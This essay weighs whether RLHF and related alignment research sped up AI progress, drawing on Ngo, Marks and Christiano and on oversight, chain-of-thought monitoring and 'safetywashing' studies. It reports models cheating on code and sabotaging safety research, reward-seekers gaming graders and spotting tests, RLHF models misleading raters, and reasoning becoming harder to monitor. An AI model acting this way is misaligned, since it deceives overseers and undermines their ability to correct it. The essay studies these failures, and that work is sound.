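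Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated in 2025 how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones. They treated oversight as a series of games and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. When the stronger model had a 400-point advantage in general ability, oversight succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in debate, but only about 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding deliberately planted flaws in code. Even in debate, oversight would fail almost half the time, which is too often for controlling a dangerous model.

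Companies have nevertheless adopted AI-assisted oversight in a less principled form. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Ngo thinks Anthropic now relies on AI help so haphazardly that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. He expects most further work on scalable oversight to produce training data for today's models without becoming good enough to supervise much more capable ones.

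Marks, who leads this work at Anthropic, says he publishes less of it than he used to because some of it applies obvious techniques to Anthropic's own systems, some would reveal how the company trains its models, and some makes them more commercially valuable. Companies may therefore have made more progress than outsiders can see. On the public evidence, Ngo is right that nobody has a method for reliably supervising models more capable than the people using them. But he is too dismissive if he means that nothing came after RLHF, because AI systems now do a lot of the checking that RLHF left to people.

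### Marks's defense and Ngo's answer

In the comments on *What just happened?*, Marks argued that RLHF was the right place to start even for someone whose goal was to study debate. If a team had started with debate and it had seemed to work, the team could not have known whether the debating had helped or the model had just benefited from human ratings. He thinks skipping simple baselines almost always backfires.

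Ngo replied that asking whether a method works gives researchers very little information. He would rather they studied debate out of curiosity, as Darwin studied birds and beetles, because they could learn a lot about it that has nothing to do with beating a baseline. Barnes and Christiano's experiments give his view some support, because they involved only people and still uncovered a central weakness of debate. No amount of experience with RLHF could have replaced those experiments. Marks's argument is stronger for a later stage, when researchers want to know how much debate improves the training of an actual model.

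Marks also thinks Ngo underrates how much worse today's AI could be. Current models could do a great deal of damage, he writes, but mostly don't because they refrain, with some help from safeguards. They could also have been nearly useless at tasks whose results a computer can't check, such as investigating another AI's behavior, or they could have lacked readable text that roughly narrates their thoughts. He considers the models' restraint, their usefulness on such tasks and their readable text valuable to anyone hoping to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe.

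Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than expected, but thinks people mostly "got lucky." He is wary of concluding from good results that the strategy was good. Marks accepts that there has been plenty of luck and that it is important to distinguish luck from useful safety work.

Another commenter objected that Marks seemed to imagine companies releasing unaligned models just as quickly as aligned ones. In reality, the commenter argued, a company that can't make a model behave can't sell it, and so has less money to build the next one. If so, some of the harm that alignment work prevents would not have happened without that work either, because the dangerous models would have arrived later. But companies are under less pressure to make models behave before release than the commenter suggests. Microsoft released its chatbot Sydney and kept it running after it had threatened people.

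Even if Marks is right about present models, RLHF deserves only part of the credit for their advantages, which he attributes largely to the decision to build AI out of language models. Anyone who credits safety researchers with those advantages also has to count the researchers' role in scaling up the models.

RLHF most plausibly deserves credit for making models useful on tasks that a computer can't check. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for an essay or an investigation the obvious source is a person's judgement. With automatic graders but no learning from preferences, models might have become excellent at mathematics but poor at helping people understand what other models were doing. However, customers also want help with essays and investigations, so companies had a strong reason to develop this ability themselves.

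### How long reasoning will stay readable

RLHF deserves less credit for readable reasoning, which comes mainly from training on human language and from letting models write before they answer. Readable reasoning is still one of the most useful tools safety researchers have. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Irving, Legg and Pachocki, calls it a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people can check what a model writes for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. By March 2026, OpenAI had found that models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told it was being monitored.

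The outlook had worsened by the end of the year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better original training could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also give a model more control over what it wrote. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the paper concluded that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

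In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported a similar trend from the AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning, and the institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

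All this supports Ngo's view about luck. Readable reasoning was largely a by-product of how companies built capable models, and further changes in how they build them could remove it. Marks can still say that it has been valuable in the meantime, since researchers have used it to catch models planning to cheat, and Højmark's team could read some of o3's reasons for siding with the grader.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

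RLHF trains a model to avoid outputs that look bad to human raters. Since some bad outputs look fine, critics worry that RLHF removes the symptoms of a problem but leaves the cause, which then becomes harder to study. Developers might also feel safe too soon and never look for a deeper solution.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the problems it covers up. They can also train with a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results, as Gao's team did with small reward models and a gold model. He therefore thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of deception. He expected that without RLHF, companies would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes, and he thought it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people to find deep solutions.

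Later experiments support both the worry and much of his reply. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each result. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers could detect this because they knew the right answers, which gave them the stronger judge that Christiano recommended.

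In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. After RLHF on ordinary chat requests, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had worked. More varied RLHF training reduced the problem, so the failure in this case was partly due to how narrowly the researchers had first applied the method.

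More variety may not be enough for a model that has learned to seek reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can score as well as an honest one in every situation its developers think to include, so training has nothing to correct. If developers catch the model misbehaving and train it to stop, it may learn only that graders dislike that behavior in that setting. Some of the models they studied recognized tests of reward-seeking. One chose what users wanted over the grader's stated preference, explaining that graders would reward this choice.

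Some of Christiano's readers thought that RLHF made models harder to understand in a more basic way. They argued that a base model predicts text, whereas nobody knows what a model is aiming for after it has learned from a small number of biased human ratings. Christiano answered that in both cases people know what training rewards but not what the resulting model pursues. He did agree that RLHF models would probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, in the extreme case even something that drove the raters insane.

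His reply to the charge of hiding problems works as long as researchers can find a judge able to see what the raters missed. Wen's team had an answer key, and Gao's had a gold model whose scores were correct by definition. Nobody yet has an equivalent for a model more capable than any person, and scalable oversight was supposed to provide one.

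## How to weigh a safety agenda's effect on capabilities

Most people in this dispute accept that RLHF made AI more useful and so sped up its development at least a little. They disagree about what researchers should do differently next time. Some would avoid projects that speed up capabilities, or at least measure the effect. Others would leave commercially useful problems to companies, or accept the speedup whenever the benefits are larger. Ngo thinks such comparisons are unreliable because people fool themselves too easily.

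### Avoiding spillover

The strictest of these rules predates ChatGPT. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. They argued that a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A project that raises a safety score by making the model smarter therefore has an unclear effect on overall safety.

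They recommended that researchers report how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. They said the most cautious researchers would look for methods that hardly affect general ability. Their example was anomaly detection, in which a model learns to flag inputs unlike those it has seen. More accurate models tend to be better at this anyway, but some methods improve it a lot without raising accuracy.

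Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training a model on user preferences about summaries or computer code can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested modeling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

They also wrote a checklist for researchers to attach to their papers. Researchers explain how their work helps safety more than capabilities, describe a way it could hasten the danger, and tick a box if the work advances any of a long list of general goals. The list includes following clear instructions, helpfulness and giving models access to the internet. InstructGPT would have needed a tick for the first two, and WebGPT for the third.

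One objection they answered was that researchers need more capable models to study long-term safety problems, which was Amodei's argument for scaling up language models at OpenAI. They replied that there were already plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers could wait and use the results of the many other people advancing capabilities.

The checklist would have flagged RLHF, but the measurements probably would not have. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and it was more truthful, but it scored about the same on standard tests of ability. Measured this way, RLHF was close to a pure gain in safety. Habryka worried about sales, investment and racing, which these tests don't measure.

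Filling in the checklist doesn't stop anyone from doing work with spillover, either. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) included it in *SuperHF*, a paper on a simpler alternative to RLHF. In their method, a language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model learns to imitate it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When the team tried many settings, 37% of its ordinary RLHF runs became unstable, while the new method remained stable. The team acknowledged that easier training could also help people who wanted to give models harmful preferences, but excused this with the argument from replaceability. They argued that RLHF was spreading anyway, so releasing simpler and hopefully safer methods was an increasingly good trade-off.

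A strict version of the rule would also exclude much alignment research. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Marks argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell. He expects this even of research on deeper problems, because methods that solve them will probably improve today's models too. He also thinks forbidding certain questions is bad for science, since anyone who studies alignment will run into questions about capabilities.

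### Measuring how far safety scores follow ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety gains.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They converted each score to z, the number of standard deviations by which a model was above or below the average on that test, and then combined the results:

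capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights w come from principal component analysis, a standard technique that spreads the models' combined scores out as much as possible. That score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and Llama-3 70B, with 70 billion, scored 4.58.

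The team then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the team counted anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

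| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
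| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly followed general ability and computing power. That half included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure roughly what RLHF trains for. A developer could therefore report progress on "alignment" just by training a bigger model. The team found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have this problem, and recommended that anyone who publishes a new benchmark also report its correlation with capabilities.

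They found an especially clear case in calibration, which means knowing how likely one is to be right. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, the score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another always says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score looks much better, at about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Across the chat models, rankings by accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with rankings by Brier score, but only 0.20 with rankings by a measure based on the first term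 alone.

The Brier score can still work well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy may hardly change. The other correlations are limited evidence of spillover because they come from comparing 26 models that differed in size, training data, developer and much else, not from changing a single model. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but buying a child bigger shoes doesn't improve reading. Similarly, more capable models may get better ratings from users, but a project that improves the ratings doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, as InstructGPT showed.

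A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting hostile prompts, so research on resisting them looks like a clear contribution to safety. But a company that fears embarrassment may release its chatbot sooner once the chatbot is harder to trick, and then earn more money to spend on the next model. Branwen thought RLHF mattered commercially for much the same reason.

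To estimate what one project caused, researchers would have to compare the same base model with and without the new method. They would also need to know how much more people would pay for the improved version and when someone else would have produced it. Ren and colleagues considered a norm of keeping the model fixed, but thought researchers would abandon it once a benchmark became popular and they could easily raise their scores by using a bigger model. The correlations Ren and colleagues report can help expose empty claims of progress on safety, but they don't measure how much time RLHF saved OpenAI.

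### Leaving commercial problems to companies

Another approach is to ask whether a safety agenda addresses legible or illegible problems, which doesn't require measuring spillover. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, drew this distinction in a 2025 post. Company leaders and politicians can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow the release of a model until someone has solved it. They may not notice an illegible one. If he is right, solving legible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones.

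Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, applied this argument to Marks's work in the comments on *What just happened?*. He wrote that companies will work on legible problems anyway, and that solving them sooner doesn't help. Once companies run into alarming failures, he argued, people will have about as much time to learn from them whether they come early or late. He thinks it matters more how many years researchers have had by then to think about problems that are harder to understand and less commercially useful to solve. Arnold accepts that most such research may fail, but thinks even learning which approaches don't work would help. Unless someone has a specific argument otherwise, he expects commercially useful safety work to be "worse than useless."

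His argument depends on whether a company would delay a model's release until an obvious fault was fixed. Suppose the company's own staff could fix the fault in a year, or in eight months with the help of ten safety researchers. If the company would have waited for the fix, the researchers' help brings the release forward by four months. That leaves four fewer months to look for hidden faults before release, and ten fewer people looking for them. But if the company was going to release the model after eight months regardless, the researchers have made it safer without bringing it forward.

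A commenter replying to Arnold similarly argued that a problem may be clear enough for a company to want to solve it but not clear enough for the world to stop until somebody does. Arnold's strong claim about time assumes that the world will stop. The commenter still accepted the weaker claim that safety researchers make less difference on legible problems because other people will eventually work on them too. On this view, making hidden problems visible is especially valuable. The commenter thought most technical staff at Anthropic would do more good testing models for an independent or government evaluator.

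Google held back LaMDA over concerns about safety and fairness, but Microsoft released Sydney and OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. These releases suggest that companies often don't hold models back, which weakens Arnold's argument about any single developer. The argument is stronger if many developers are cautious.

Someone looking for a neglected safety problem in 2016 could easily have chosen learning from human feedback, but by 2021 OpenAI had customers who wanted the result. A rule for choosing neglected problems therefore has to include when to stop working on a problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that whether a problem is neglected is a question for individuals deciding what to do next. If a whole field abandons every problem that isn't neglected, those problems will soon become neglected too.

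### Accepting spillover when the benefits are larger

Christiano and Marks both think speeding up AI is a downside to weigh against the benefits of safety research. On that view, proof that RLHF accelerated AI isn't enough to decide whether the work was a mistake.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each week sooner that dangerous AI arrives adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A project that brings it 12 weeks closer adds 0.12 points, or about 1 chance in 800, while one that brings it half a week closer adds 0.005 points, or 1 chance in 20,000. If each project's safety benefits reduce the risk by 0.05 points, the second is clearly worthwhile and the first does more harm than good. A project with the same benefits would break even if it brought dangerous AI five weeks closer.

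Half a week is about what Christiano guessed for his own work at OpenAI, and 12 weeks is the middle of Habryka's range for the release of ChatGPT. Those estimates concern different events, but they give an idea of how far apart reasonable people can be. The risk per week is also a guess. If it could be ten times higher or lower, the possible costs are as follows, in percentage points of risk:

| Risk added by each lost week | Half a week lost | 12 weeks lost |
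|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.2 |

The highest figure is 2,400 times the lowest, so a researcher can pick a favorable number without being obviously dishonest. The benefits are at least as hard to estimate. Estimates of the benefits and of the effect on capabilities also need the same allowance for what others would have done anyway.

Marks acknowledges that such estimates are biased because people can observe the results of what they did more easily than the results of what they refrained from doing. In hindsight, they tend to favor having acted, especially in ways that gave them more power to act again. As one check, he asks himself how he would feel about publishing his research. If he would be glad for every developer to have it, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. This guards against one selfish motive, but a result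 that is good for everyone to know can still speed up the whole field.

This approach describes the decision most accurately, since nobody should reject a large benefit to avoid a trivial delay, but it is also the easiest to abuse.

### Distrusting the calculation

In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to attempts to time a stock market bubble. An investor may think prices are absurdly high but buy anyway, planning to sell before the crash. Other investors have the same plan, and everyone who follows it makes the bubble bigger. Ngo doesn't trust himself or almost anyone else in the field to account for this effect correctly.

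In a comment, he gives a stylized account of how the justifications became more indirect. Christiano's early theory addressed the hard part of alignment directly, RLHF was justified as a step toward such research, and larger language models were justified as a step toward RLHF. He says each step gave people more room to rationalize, and few colleagues were willing to speak up when they thought someone was rationalizing.

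Ngo's first remedy is for people to choose as if they were also choosing for many others, because colleagues may copy them and people who reason similarly tend to make similar decisions. A researcher who might join a reckless company to reduce the harm it does would have to ask what would happen if hundreds of people joined for that reason. Ngo thinks people who followed this principle would also prefer research that rewards long investigation to research that helps only if few people do it.

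One commenter imagined that everyone worried about extinction had stayed away from capabilities work for the past 15 years. The commenter argued that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would still have carried on, though more slowly, and that nobody running a major company would have been warning about AI when it became dangerous. Another commenter noticed that this argument used Ngo's own principle, imagining that everyone acts alike, to reach the opposite conclusion. The principle is a good way to expose some excuses, but applying it still requires guessing how history would have gone.

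Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs change or prove wrong. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded more easily when the company began advancing them. He thinks individuals should make these statements because nobody feels responsible for a group's statements.

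Of his proposals, this one takes the least effort and is the hardest to object to. It could also have been useful in Christiano's case. If Christiano had promised in 2018 to reconsider unless debate worked with models as small as he expected, he would have had to keep that promise around 2020, before OpenAI turned RLHF into a product. He might well have found good reasons to continue, but he would have had to give them in public.

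Ngo's most severe proposal is to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as rationalization by default. He would make an exception for people who have shown great integrity, such as those who could be trusted to expose wrongdoing by their own employer. A commenter agreed that such reasoning is difficult and that rationalization is probably common, but saw no great alternative. The commenter argued that such a strict norm would demand too much conformity and exclude too many plausible ways of doing good. Ngo answered that capabilities researchers also say they can't see what else to do, and then carry on. He wrote that if people in the field can't find a better approach, they should "go sit on a beach somewhere."

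The commenter has the stronger argument. Someone who avoids AI research because it would speed up AI progress is also relying on a counterfactual that is hard to evaluate. If nobody can use such arguments, people will choose based on habit or money, or defer to whoever is considered to have integrity. Ngo is right that people should demand stronger arguments from those who benefit from the conclusion.

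Ngo also reconsidered his view of RLHF during the discussion. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of mainstream alignment research, had liked the RLHF work. Another explained that he had liked the 2020 summarization paper because the team realized the method would break down if pushed too far, and then measured how far. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and wrote that it might move him from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably to thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

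### Keeping results private

Researchers who discover something useful to both safety and capabilities can also keep it private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, announced in 2018 that it would not disclose most of its new research by default. Ngo praises MIRI for this in *What just happened?*. He originally contrasted MIRI with Amodei, who he thought had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on how language models improve with scale. He withdrew that claim after commenters said that OpenAI had kept the work private for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

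Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes or building on the work, and Marks considers it bad for scientific progress. It also delays others only until they find the same thing themselves. MIRI reported in 2020 that its main undisclosed research had made too little progress to continue, and outsiders can't tell how much the secrecy had protected.

Another problem, Kulveit argues, is that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He thinks his group in Prague might have grown and made its members richer and better known if it had pursued the ideas for better language models that it kept quiet about in 2023. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has improved since 2026.

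He makes the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for leaving OpenAI and warning about the dangers. With even more foresight, Kokotajlo might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Safety researchers may therefore reward people for leaving jobs they would have preferred those people not to take.

One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea. The hash, a short code computed from a document, would let the author prove later that the document existed without revealing it in the meantime. Another had considered this but decided it wasn't worth the trouble, because a vague note proves little and showing that an idea was any good could take a lot of writing or even experiments. A third suggested blaming people for harmful work instead, since anyone can claim credit for things they didn't do.

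Ngo replies that groups that do notice and reward restraint will be more effective in the long run, even if they stay small. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep making such sacrifices. He has found that people seldom decide to do harm for money, and more often come to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful. If he is right, funders who want researchers to withhold dangerous results will have to pay them to do so, and trust some who can't show their best work to anyone else.

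### Oversight of tasks that a computer can't check

These rules conflict on one of the main current agendas, training and supervising AI on tasks that no program can grade. Marks gives the example of asking a model to investigate an incident and write a report that gives the reader a broadly accurate idea of what happened. He wants models to be good at this because he expects people to need AI help to make later models safe. Ngo thinks the lack of a way to grade such tasks may be the next big obstacle to more capable AI.

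Under the checklist from Hendrycks and Mazeika, this work would count as advancing helpfulness, informativeness and reasoning. Ren and colleagues are harsher and think many oversight methods amount to repackaged ways of answering questions better. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets commonly used to study oversight, are among those that follow general ability most closely.

That criticism is too broad. Khan and colleagues took their stories from QuALITY, but they compared the same judges with and without a debate, so a more capable judge or a different test can't explain the improvement. The correlation is a good reason to distrust a developer that reports a higher QuALITY score as progress on oversight, but it doesn't discredit an experiment on whether debate helps a judge.

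A better test would use a strong model that sometimes tries to mislead its overseer. Researchers could measure how many of its deceptions a new method catches, and separately how much the method improves the model's ordinary work. If the method mostly improves reports for customers, companies would probably develop it anyway. People concerned about safety have more reason to work on a method that mostly exposes deliberate deception, because customers will pay less for protection against something they haven't noticed.

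This division would address much of Arnold's argument without requiring researchers to abandon the field. It is imperfect because a method for catching lies can also supply a better reward for training. Researchers could follow Ngo's advice by saying in advance what would make them stop. For example, they might agree to stop if, after two years, their methods had clearly improved products but still failed whenever a stronger model tried to deceive them.

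### Automated alignment research

The other agenda is to have AI do alignment research. Marks describes a plan to develop a series of AI systems and use each to help make the next one safe. For this to work, each system must be good enough at alignment research to help, and must not take over or sabotage the research. Since the plan could fail at any step, he thinks even small improvements are valuable, such as making a model slightly less likely to sabotage safety work.

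Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Anthropic seems to have pushed hard over the preceding year to make models better at alignment research, and he suspects that Leike, who now works there, had a lot to do with it. He objects that this is extremely similar to making models better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that researchers pursuing this agenda a few years earlier would have invented reasoning models along the way. He also thinks nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed.

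Another commenter, who had worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, called the argument for making models better at conceptual research "a very tenuous story of impact" and wished people would stop. A different commenter thought spillover mattered less if AI would do most of the alignment work. In that case a more capable model might solve more safety problems than it created. This is possible, but it assumes that people can trust the model's work, and establishing that trust is a large part of the research's purpose.

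The 2022 checklist lists both "researching" and "recursive self-improvement" as general goals, so avoiding spillover would rule out this agenda almost by definition. A correlation with a benchmark would not show whether the agenda favors safety. Researchers would have to test whether a change in one model's training improved its safety research more than its capabilities research. Companies already have strong reasons to want an AI that does research well, so Arnold's argument also counts against helping them build one.

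Safety work that speeds up automated AI research could do more harm than RLHF. Christiano expects automated research to produce years of algorithmic progress within months. At the hypothetical rate of 0.01 points a week, bringing this forward by half a year would add 0.26 points of risk, and each week lost so close to the danger may add more than 0.01 points. The work could also do more good than RLHF if automated research turns out to be the only way for safety work to keep up.

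The case is weakest for training models to be better researchers in general, and stronger for checking whether the safety research they already do is reliable. These checks include planting errors to see whether an AI reviewer reports them, testing whether models hold back on safety tasks, and having people repeat a sample of the results. They could still speed up capabilities, because a company that trusts its automated researchers will use them more. But they could also give the company a reason to stop, which better automated researchers alone would not.
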